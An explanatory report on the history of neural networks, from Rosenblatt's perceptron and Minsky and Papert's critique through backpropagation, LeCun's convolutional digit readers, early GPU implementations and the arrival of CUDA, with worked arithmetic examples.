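# Small experiments that preceded major AI breakthroughs: neural networks, GPUs, CUDA and transformers

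## What neural networks, GPUs, CUDA and transformers are

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that compute their output using a large collection of adjustable numbers. To train a network to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8, a computer adjusts these numbers on thousands of examples until the program gets most of them right, so nobody has to write rules for telling the digits apart. Most current artificial intelligence uses neural networks, including image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. The largest networks need data centers full of specialized chips.

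Several of the ideas behind these technologies started in experiments that a few people ran on modest equipment. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a device that sorted simple patterns. In 2012 two graduate students in Toronto and their supervisor trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two gaming graphics cards. Two years later researchers in Montreal tested a mechanism called attention on translation, using one graphics chip. In 2017 eight researchers at Google made attention the core of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Many other experiments from the same years looked promising but led nowhere.

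### Neurons, layers and parameters

A neural network consists of many small computing units, or neurons. The name goes back to a simplified model of the nerve cell from 1943, but modern networks no longer draw on biology, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one extra number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*:

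z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = f(z)

Jurafsky and Martin work through a neuron with inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding these to the bias gives 0.87. The textbook uses the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), for *f*. It turns any number into one between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70. A simpler function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0, so it would give 0.87.

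Without the non-linear function, there would be no point in building large networks. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, in the same way that doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. A network without the function is therefore equivalent to one linear transformation, however many layers it has, as Aalto University's course material explains. With the function, a network can represent curves, thresholds and combinations of conditions.

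A layer is a set of neurons that all work on the same inputs. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Suppose a network recognizes handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 784 brightness values. A first layer of 100 neurons needs 784 weights and one bias per neuron, or 78,500 numbers. An output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit, adds 1,010 more. These 79,510 numbers are the network's parameters, and their values determine how well a network of this shape recognizes digits.

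### Training, test sets and benchmarks

Training adjusts a network's parameters, usually from random starting values, to reduce its errors on examples. At each step, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

To see what "direction" means, suppose the neuron above should have output 1 instead of 0.705. Raising the first weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the output to 0.715. Raising the third weight by the same amount would lift it only to 0.707, because that weight multiplies a much smaller input. The first weight therefore gets the bigger adjustment. Testing weights one at a time would take too long in a large network, so backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight in a single pass from the output layer back to the input.

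Researchers make these adjustments using a set of examples called the training set. They keep a separate test set out of training, because a network with enough parameters can fit the quirks of its training examples and still fail on new ones. MNIST, the usual collection for handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to NumPy's tutorial. Nielsen's *Neural networks and deep learning* reports a network that correctly classifies 9,967 of the 10,000 test images.

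A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to score and compare different methods. Some datasets become benchmarks mainly because researchers start using them that way. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101, a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, during her doctorate. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, it became a standard for the field as other researchers began to train on its pictures and compare their scores. Shared tests make progress visible, but if many groups try many variants and publish the ones that score best, some of the improvement will come from luck or from tuning to that test.

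### Why the arithmetic suits a graphics chip

The weights of the 100-neuron layer above form a table, or matrix, with 100 rows and 784 columns. Researchers normally process images in batches, and the pixels of, say, 64 images form a second matrix with 784 rows and 64 columns. Multiplying the two matrices gives 6,400 weighted sums, one for each neuron on each image. Adding the biases and then applying the non-linear function gives the layer's output.

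Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations, according to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, because each of the M × N results needs K multiplications and about as many additions. For the digit layer, that comes to roughly 10 million operations. Training a layer in which every neuron receives every input adds two more matrix multiplications, according to Nvidia, one to calculate how the error depends on the weights and one to calculate how it depends on the layer's inputs.

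None of the 6,400 results depends on any other, so hardware can compute many of them at the same time. A computer's central processor, or CPU, gains little from this because it can run only a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, runs thousands at once, each more slowly, and does far more work in total, as Nvidia explains in its programming guide. Engineers designed GPUs this way for games, which require a chip to calculate the colors of many points on the screen many times a second. Neural networks also require many independent calculations. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing general programs for its GPUs, so scientists no longer have to express their calculations as graphics tasks.

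Much of a GPU can go unused when a small network runs on small batches. If a researcher feeds in one image at a time, for example, the second matrix shrinks to a single column, and the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory while its arithmetic units are idle.

Researchers measure how much arithmetic a job requires by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Dividing a job's FLOP by a chip's FLOP/s gives the shortest time in which the chip could finish. The H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, is rated at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the reduced precision common in AI, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). At that speed, a job of a trillion FLOP would take about a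 thousandth of a second.

### Attention and the transformer

Convolutional and recurrent networks are two older designs that come up often in this history. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The most common recurrent design before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory).

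Early recurrent neural translation systems had to encode a whole source sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before producing the first word of the translation. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Large Language Models* (2023) recounts how attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2014, eased this limitation. Attention is a weighted average over many items, here the words of the source sentence. The network computes new weights from the data for each word of the translation.

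*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that uses attention instead of recurrence and convolution. Its other main component is an ordinary feed-forward network like the digit reader above. During training, a GPU can process all the words of a sentence together because it doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next.

Almost all of this is again matrix multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations in one layer of BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went on minor steps that involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data to and from memory. A FLOP count is therefore a fair measure of how much calculation an experiment needed, but a poor guide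 to how long it took.

### What counts as a small experiment

In this report, a small experiment is one that a few people ran on hardware that was cheap or ordinary for its time. Size can also be measured by how long the experiment took or how many operations it used in total, and an experiment that is small by one measure can be large by another.

AlexNet was a small experiment in people and equipment, but not in the number of operations used to train it. Alex Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Computer History Museum). He spent about a year adjusting and retraining it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and only two of the 2012 systems in its list used more. The two cards gave Krizhevsky's group in Toronto a cheap way to do this much arithmetic.

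The transformer is nearly the reverse. It was small compared with other systems of its time, and hardly by any other standard. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one nine-hundredth of what Google's translation system GNMT had used the year before. But its paper had eight authors and the backing of Google, one of the world's richest technology companies.

Everything before 2018 would look tiny compared with the present. At its rated speed, a single H100 could do the arithmetic needed to train AlexNet in about eight minutes. Each of Krizhevsky's cards had 512 arithmetic units, while Nvidia's 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has 21,760, by Oregon State University's count. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a billion times AlexNet's total.

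An experiment's size therefore has to be judged against the typical training compute of its period, which has grown at different rates over time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train 123 milestone systems. Its trend line rises from about 30,000 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, doubling roughly every 20 months, and then doubles about every six months. The typical total grows about 64-fold in a decade at the first rate and about a million-fold at the second. The early trend rests on only 19 systems, so it is a weak guide to any single year, but it is enough to show that a ten-year gap meant a much smaller difference in compute in 1985 than in 2015.

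### Chronology, 1957 to 2018

Understanding AI and Hsu give many of the dates up to 2012. Some accounts date CUDA to 2006, when Nvidia announced it, and others to 2007, when Nvidia made it generally available.

- **1957:** Frank Rosenblatt describes the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights.
- **1958:** Rosenblatt presents the perceptron to the public.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of such networks.
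- **1986:** David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their work on backpropagation.
- **1989:** Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs train a convolutional network on handwritten postal digits.
- **1998:** LeCun and colleagues describe a convolutional network for reading documents.
- **1999:** Nvidia launches the chip that it markets as the first GPU.
- **2004:** Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung run a neural network on a graphics card.
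- **2005:** Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard train a neural network on a graphics card.
- **October 2006:** Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard present convolutional networks on a GPU.
- **November 2006:** Nvidia announces CUDA.
- **2007:** Nvidia releases CUDA.
- **2009:** Fei-Fei Li's group publishes ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled pictures.
- **2009:** Hinton's group uses CUDA to train a network for speech recognition.
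- **2010:** Li's group holds the first ImageNet contest.
- **2011:** Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland enter DanNet, a GPU-trained network, in image contests.
- **2012:** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton enter AlexNet in the ImageNet contest.
- **2014:** Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio publish attention for translation.
- **2016:** Ankur Parikh and colleagues publish an attention network without recurrence for comparing sentences.
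- **2017:** Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues publish the transformer.
- **2018:** OpenAI publishes GPT-1, a language model with the transformer design.

### The kinds of evidence

Explaining why these experiments grew takes several kinds of evidence beyond a list of dates. The original papers are the best record of designs, hardware and error rates, although researchers seldom write up failed attempts. Motives and accidents have to come from the researchers' recollections, which they gave after they knew the outcome. Rival approaches from the same years offer a comparison, since some of them also had clever ideas and cheap hardware. Modern reruns of old experiments can change one ingredient at a time, which the original researchers rarely had the computing time to do. Surveys of many innovations help correct for the fact that the famous cases are famous because they worked. Deciding whether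 an improvement was a sudden jump requires benchmark records from the years before it.

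## The first neural networks: perceptron to postal digits, 1957 to 1998

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The perceptron began as a theory of memory by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work from July 1957 (Rosenblatt, 1962). In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed that learning only changes the connections through which the next stimulus passes, and that the brain keeps no copies of what the senses take in. Many theorists of the time assumed instead that the brain stores coded copies and recognizes something by finding the matching one.

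His design has three stages. A "retina" of light-sensitive points sends on-or-off signals to a set of association units. Each association unit is connected to randomly chosen points, some of which add to its total while others subtract from it. The unit fires if the total reaches a threshold. The association units send signals to a few response units, which give the machine's answer. Learning changes only the strength of the association units' signals, not the connections from the retina, so a perceptron has a single layer of adjustable weights.

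Rosenblatt analyzed several learning rules. In one group, the experimenter could reward or punish the machine, which raised or lowered the strength of the units that had just been active. He calculated that a perceptron with several thousand association units would make almost no mistakes telling squares from circles. He also simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704 mainframe and wrote that the results confirmed his main predictions, though he left the figures for a later report.

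The first public demonstration took place at the US Weather Bureau in Washington on July 7, 1958. It too was a simulation on a five-ton IBM 704, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. The *New York Times* reported that the computer learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts.

The publicity went far beyond this task. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also claimed that people could build conscious brains that would copy themselves on an assembly line. Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical paper. He wrote that a perceptron could learn to name a color or a shape, but that an instruction such as "Name the object left of the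 square" was generally too hard for it, because the answer depends on a relationship between two things. He thought this would take a system "more advanced in principle".

### The Mark I and what it could sort

Some accounts, including Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, link the July 1958 headlines to the room-sized Mark I Perceptron. But the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory did not show the Mark I to the press until June 23, 1960, according to SNAC's archive listing *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*.

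*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the hardware. The retina was a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors in the back of a modified camera. A plugboard connected it to 512 association units, which fed eight response units. Each association unit stored its weight as the position of a dial (a potentiometer), which a small electric motor turned during training. At full voltage the dial moved about one-sixteenth of a turn per minute. To erase the memory before a new experiment, the operator waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, moved a switch, and waited about another ten minutes.

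The training method that generally worked best was error correction. The operator showed the machine a pattern and let it answer. If a response unit was wrong, the operator closed a switch that sent a correcting voltage to the active association units behind that answer, and checked every few seconds until the answer changed. Correct answers led to no adjustment. In modern notation, with answers and inputs of 0 or 1, the rule is:

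new weight = old weight + (right answer − machine's answer) × input

Suppose two active association units have weights of 1 and −2, and the response unit fires if their sum is above 0. The sum is −1, so the machine outputs 0. If the correct output is 1, both weights rise by 1, to 2 and −1. The sum is now 1, so the machine outputs 1. The weights of inactive units don't change.

Rosenblatt's group proved that if some setting of the weights sorts all the training examples correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. The proof doesn't guarantee that such a setting exists. The mathematician Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, at first didn't believe the result but later accepted it.

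The engineer Albert Murray tested the Mark I on patterns that might matter for reading aerial photographs. He trained it to respond to one target, then showed it the target and other patterns in various positions, always upright (Murray, 1961, *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*).

| Target | Other patterns | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 59% |
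| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 17% |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 | 29% |
| Ship outline in clutter | Clutter alone | 20 of 24 | 12% |
| Aircraft in a protective enclosure | Aircraft alone, empty enclosure, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 | 6% |

The machine rarely missed a target, but it often responded to other things as well. When Murray combined its answers from four positions on the retina, false alarms for the cross fell from 27% to 3%. With some training on patterns to ignore, they fell to zero in 30 trials. The ships and aircraft were filled-in tracings, which were much easier than real photographs. Murray used tracings because the coarse black-and-white retina would have reduced an ordinary aerial photograph to "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots".

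These tests also show that the perceptron generalized by grouping patterns according to how many retinal points they shared, not by their shape. A square on the left of the retina and an identical square on the right have no points in common, so training the perceptron on one did not help it recognize the other. Rosenblatt repeatedly acknowledged this limit, as the sociologist of science Mikel Olazaran documents in his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Murray's machine could find a target in many positions only because he had trained it on examples that covered the retina.

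### What one layer cannot do

Minsky had attended the Bronx High School of Science with Rosenblatt, and the two argued about perceptrons at conferences from the late 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a fellow mathematician at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can compute.

The standard illustration of their criticism is exclusive-or. A neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0. The four cases then require:

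- inputs 0 and 0: b ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0: w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0 and 1: w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so it is also above 0. The last line requires the opposite, so no weights will work. On a graph, the two cases that should fire are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

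Two extra neurons between the inputs and the output solve the problem. One fires if at least one input is 1 (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0). The other fires only if both are (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). The output neuron gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2, and has a bias of −0.5. Its total is −0.5 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and −1.5 when both are, so it fires only when exactly one input is 1. Neurons in an intermediate layer like this are called hidden neurons.

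The Mark I had association units between its inputs and its output neuron, so it could solve exclusive-or. An association unit wired to both points, with a high enough threshold, does the job of the "both" neuron. *The Perceptron*, an article in *IISc Connect*, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Science, states that the machine could never solve exclusive-or, which is true of a neuron connected directly to the two inputs but not of the Mark I. The book's theorems therefore concern how much of the picture each association unit needs as input.

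One theorem concerns parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for two points, and it requires a unit that receives input from both. For a larger retina, some unit must receive input from every point. Another theorem concerns connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert considered units that each receive input from only a small circular area. They drew a long figure in two pieces that becomes connected if its left end or its right end is changed, but not both. Let s be the machine's total for the original figure, and let a and b be the amounts that the left and right changes add. No unit receives input from both ends, so making both changes gives s + a + b. Classifying all four figures correctly requires s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0, which is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or.

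Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program can check connectedness with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. Block also objected that the simple perceptron was only a "temporary handhold" on the way to machines with more layers. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about those machines comparable to their results for one layer, only what they called an "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron would be fruitless.

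### Why the field declined

According to IISc Connect, the book started the first "AI winter", a long slump in neural network research and its funding. Papert told a version of this story himself in an ironic fairy tale, reprinted in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, he and Minsky are huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks, so that her jealous sister, symbolic AI, can keep the Defense Department's research money. Symbolic AI programs computers with explicit rules and symbols.

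Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the trouble had begun years before the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent the early 1960s trying to train networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow recalled that they tried repeatedly and never succeeded. By about 1965 the group was moving to adaptive antennas, where a single adjustable neuron worked very well. A team at the nearby Stanford Research Institute failed at the same problem while running out of money, and by 1966 it had turned to symbolic AI and a mobile robot named Shakey. Rosenblatt kept working on a machine meant to see, hear and speak, but he lost most of his grants and died in a boating accident in 1971.

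Historians and other writers still disagree about the main cause. In the online essay *the perceptron controversy*, Liu blames technical limits, since researchers had no way to train larger networks. Olazaran puts more weight on institutions, arguing that the funding and prestige of symbolic AI led people to treat theorems about networks with one adjustable layer as conclusive about all neural networks. The book's arguments also had influence before it was published, since Minsky had been making many of them for a decade.

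The technical explanation better fits the start of the decline, because two of the three main groups had given up before 1969 on training several layers. The book and the loss of funding better explain why the decline lasted so long. Minsky boasted in 1981 that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on the subject. He was exaggerating, since a few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg, had continued to publish.

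### Backpropagation

The missing method had to work out how each weight in an early layer affects an error that appears only at the output. This is very difficult with on-or-off neurons, because a small change to an early weight usually has no effect but occasionally flips a neuron completely, so there is no slope to follow. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid remove this obstacle because a small change in a weight then produces a small change in the output.

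An example network has one input of 1, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Both neurons use sigmoid functions and have no biases. The first weight is 0.5, the second is 2, and the correct output is 1.

hidden neuron: h = sigmoid(0.5 × 1) = 0.622

output neuron: y = sigmoid(2 × 0.622) = 0.776

error: E = ½ × (0.776 − 1)² = 0.0250

The chain rule of calculus says that the effect of a weight on the error is the product of the effects at each step between them. Backpropagation starts at the output:

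1. The error changes with the output at a rate of y − 1 = −0.224.
2. The sigmoid's slope at the output is y × (1 − y) = 0.174. Multiplying the two gives −0.0388.
3. The second weight multiplies h, so its effect on the error is −0.0388 × 0.622 = −0.0242.
4. To go back to the hidden neuron, multiply −0.0388 by the second weight, 2, which gives −0.0776.
5. The hidden neuron's slope is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235. Multiplying by this and by the input of 1 gives −0.0182, the effect of the first weight.

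Both effects are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Subtracting each effect from its weight changes the weights to 0.518 and 2.024. The output rises to 0.781 and the error falls to 0.0241. The method saves a lot of work by reusing results, as step 4 does with the number from step 2. In a larger network, the calculation for each layer needs only the results from the layer after it. If a hidden neuron feeds several others, the method adds up the values passed back from each of them.

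Several people found this method independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis as a way to track how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Paul Werbos described how to use it to fit models in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. Neither thesis had much effect on neural network research at the time.

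Interest in neural networks had already begun to recover when backpropagation became widely known. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that could recall a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Carver Mead, a colleague at Caltech, told Clavin in an interview for *The Roots of Neural Networks* that this was when people started to think neural networks might be useful. Hsu writes that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams then "rediscovered" backpropagation in San Diego, and their 1986 papers made it popular.

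Their short paper in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, relied on toy problems. In one, a network received a row of six on-or-off inputs and had to detect whether the row was symmetrical about its middle. It had two hidden neurons and learned the task after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. In each hidden neuron, the learned weights for inputs at equal distances from the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row canceled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical row could cancel.

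Another network learned the family trees of 12 English and 12 Italian people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "has aunt", it had to name the relative. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and it answered the other four correctly, though four questions are a very small test. Some hidden neurons came to represent nationality and generation, although the inputs contained no information about either. This was the more important result, because it showed that hidden neurons could develop useful categories that nobody had designed, which Widrow's group had been unable to achieve.

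### LeCun's digit readers

Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs in 1988. There he and his colleagues applied backpropagation to a practical task, reading handwritten ZIP codes. They described the results in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They used 9,298 digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, and scaled each to 16 by 16 pixels.

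The network was convolutional. Each neuron in its first layer took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all 64 neurons in a group applied the same 25 weights at different places in the image. A group that learned to detect a short vertical stroke on the left of the image could therefore also detect one on the right, which a perceptron could not do. The layer had 12 such groups, or 768 neurons, but only 300 weights apart from the biases. It would have needed 196,608 if every neuron had used its own weight for every pixel.

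A second convolutional layer combined these features, and two ordinary layers turned them into a choice among ten digits. The network had 9,760 parameters. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. Andrej Karpathy repeated it on a laptop in 2022. The network misread 10 of the training digits and 102 of the test digits, a test error rate of 5.0%. Because a post office can send doubtful cases to a human sorter, the team also measured how many digits the network would have to reject to get 99% of the rest right, which was about 12%.

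LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described a larger version, LeNet-5, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). It had seven layers and about 60,000 parameters. It misclassified 0.95% of the test images in the MNIST digit set, and 0.8% when the team added distorted copies of the training images to the training set. Training took two to three days on one processor of a Silicon Graphics server.

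By then, banks had been using LeCun's technology for several years to read the amounts on checks. At one point it read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers*, as quoted by Understanding AI. LeCun's group had first demonstrated the method on fewer than 10,000 digits.

### Why larger images were out of reach

The digit readers did not lead directly to networks that could recognize objects in photographs, because training on larger images would have taken too long. The 1989 network took three days to train on images of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 times as many positions, so applying the same filters at all of them would take about 256 times as much calculation, and training would take more than two years. This estimate leaves out color, as well as the additional filters and training images needed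 because photographs of animals or furniture vary far more than digits do.

The number of parameters also grows. Sharing weights keeps the convolutional layers small, but the first ordinary layer needs a separate weight for each combination of position and feature. That layer had 5,760 weights in the 1989 network. With the larger image it would have almost 1.5 million, and a few thousand examples would be far too few to set them reliably. Understanding AI notes that collecting many more examples would have been hugely expensive before web image search and online crowdsourcing.

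Researchers also had good alternatives. In the 1998 comparison on MNIST, a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, matched LeNet-5's best error rate of 0.8%. Such methods had a cleaner mathematical theory, and by 2008 many researchers preferred them. The design of neural networks needed little change. AlexNet, in 2012, was built much like LeCun's networks of the 1990s but had about a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5.

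## Neural networks on graphics chips before and after CUDA, 2004 to 2010

By 2004, a graphics card costing a few hundred dollars could do some of a neural network's arithmetic faster than a computer's main processor. But the cards were hard to program because researchers could control them only through graphics commands, so they had to express the network's calculations as drawing operations.

### Computing by drawing

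Graphics cards build scenes out of triangles. According to *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026), programmers gained the ability to write their own shaders around 2001. Shaders are small programs that run while the card draws. A vertex shader runs once for each corner of a triangle and sets that corner's position. A pixel shader runs once for each pixel inside the triangle and sets its color. It can look up values in textures, the stored images that games use for surfaces such as brick or grass. Since a color is a few numbers, a pixel shader can also do calculations unrelated to color.

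Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung of Soongsil University in Seoul ran a neural network on a graphics card in *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004). They stored the weights as one texture and a large batch of inputs as another, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, the shader multiplied row *i* of the weights by column *j* of the inputs and added up the products. A second pass added the biases and applied the sigmoid. For a layer of 100 neurons and a batch of 64 images, the rectangle would be 100 by 64 pixels, and each of the 6,400 pixel values would be one neuron's weighted sum for one image.

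Oh and Jung's network, which had 30 neurons in each hidden layer, detected text in pictures. It examined windows of 11 by 11 pixels to identify which pixels belonged to text. It ran about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro graphics card than on a CPU. Creating the textures took 88% of the card's time, and the network's calculations took the other 12%. They used the card only to run the network, not to train it. They gave no details of the CPU or its program, so the factor of 20 is hard to interpret.

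A group at Microsoft had the same idea. The patent application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning techniques*, has a priority date of December 9, 2003, four weeks before the journal received Oh and Jung's paper. The group wanted to speed up training because a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more to train, depending on the language. One of the three had seen several projects fail with special-purpose hardware, which was expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A gaming card cost $200 to $500, and the next generation would run the same program faster.

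Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits. Training was much harder than running a finished network and took about twenty different shaders. Pixels can't exchange values while the card is drawing them, so the group had to compute each long sum over several passes, each combining the partial results of the one before.

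The connection between the processor and the card was also slow. It carried about a gigabyte per second toward the card and much less in the other direction, since a card normally sends its results to a screen. The group therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent the digits in batches of 1,000. Even so, the network needed at least 300 hidden neurons before each digit required enough arithmetic to offset the transfer time.

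The table shows training speeds relative to that of the group's basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Intel's library is a set of routines optimized for the same processor.

| Hidden neurons | Intel's library | ATI Radeon X800 | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| 600 | 2.2× | 5.9× | 2.3× |
| 1,000 | 2.2× | 7.0× | 3.3× |

The ATI card was the fastest, but its results were unusable. It stored numbers with 24 bits, of which 16 held the digits, so changing a weight by less than about one part in 65,000 had no effect. That was more than precise enough for pixel colors, but training consists largely of changes that small, and the network ended up with about twice the error rate of one trained on the processor. The Nvidia card used 32 bits and matched the processor's accuracy.

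Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard extended the work to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). A program that works through a convolutional layer's image patches one by one spends much of its time on bookkeeping. Chellapilla's group instead copied each patch into its own row of a large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication could compute the whole layer. In the first layer of LeCun's 1989 digit reader, a matrix of 64 patches with 25 pixels each would be multiplied by a matrix of 25 weights for each of 12 filters, giving the values of the layer's 768 neurons. Copying the patches takes extra memory because neighboring patches overlap, but chips do large matrix multiplications very efficiently.

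The group tested this on MNIST and on a set of 94 printed characters, according to a summary by OpenGenus. Rearranging the calculation and using an optimized matrix library made training 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor. A graphics card made it 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. Most of the improvement therefore came from rearranging the calculation.

### From Brook to CUDA

Ian Buck, the second author of the 2005 paper, had been working on the programming problem as a student at Stanford. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented Brook, an extension of the programming language C. A Brook programmer writes a short function, or kernel, and applies it to every item in a long list of data, or stream. Brook's software translates the kernel into shaders, as KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack* explains. Buck also designed Brook to encourage programmers to do a lot of arithmetic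 on each number they move, according to the *Brook Specification v0.2*. In his doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (2006), he wrote that graphics chips costing a few hundred dollars could perform more than 60 billion operations per second.

Buck had moved to Nvidia by the time the 2005 paper appeared. On November 8, 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which, like Brook, extends C and applies kernels to many pieces of data at once. Brook ran on chips designed only for graphics, but Nvidia built new hardware for CUDA. Its GeForce 8800 chips had up to 128 cores that could exchange data through shared memory, and CUDA programs reached them through a separate computing driver, according to Digital Engineering's *NVIDIA Unveils CUDA*. The cards cost $599 and $449, and Nvidia expected to sell them first to "hardcore gamers", the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics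 Chips* (2006).

A public test version of CUDA followed. Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business, suggested using it for seismic surveys, bioscience and financial modeling, but did not mention neural networks. The finished version, CUDA 1.0, came out in 2007 alongside Tesla, a line of Nvidia products for data centers and scientific workstations.

### Threads, blocks and two kinds of memory

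A CUDA program runs thousands of copies of a function called a kernel. Each copy, or thread, works on a different piece of the data. The programmer groups the threads into blocks of up to 512. The GeForce GTX 280, from 2008, has 30 multiprocessors with eight cores each. Each block runs on one multiprocessor, and the blocks can run in any order, so the same program works on chips with more or fewer multiprocessors.

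Global memory is large, about a gigabyte on the GTX 280, and every thread can use it. Shared memory is about ten times as fast, but it holds only 16 kilobytes per multiprocessor, and only the threads of one block can use it. Reading from global memory is much faster when neighboring threads read neighboring locations, because the chip can then combine their requests into one.

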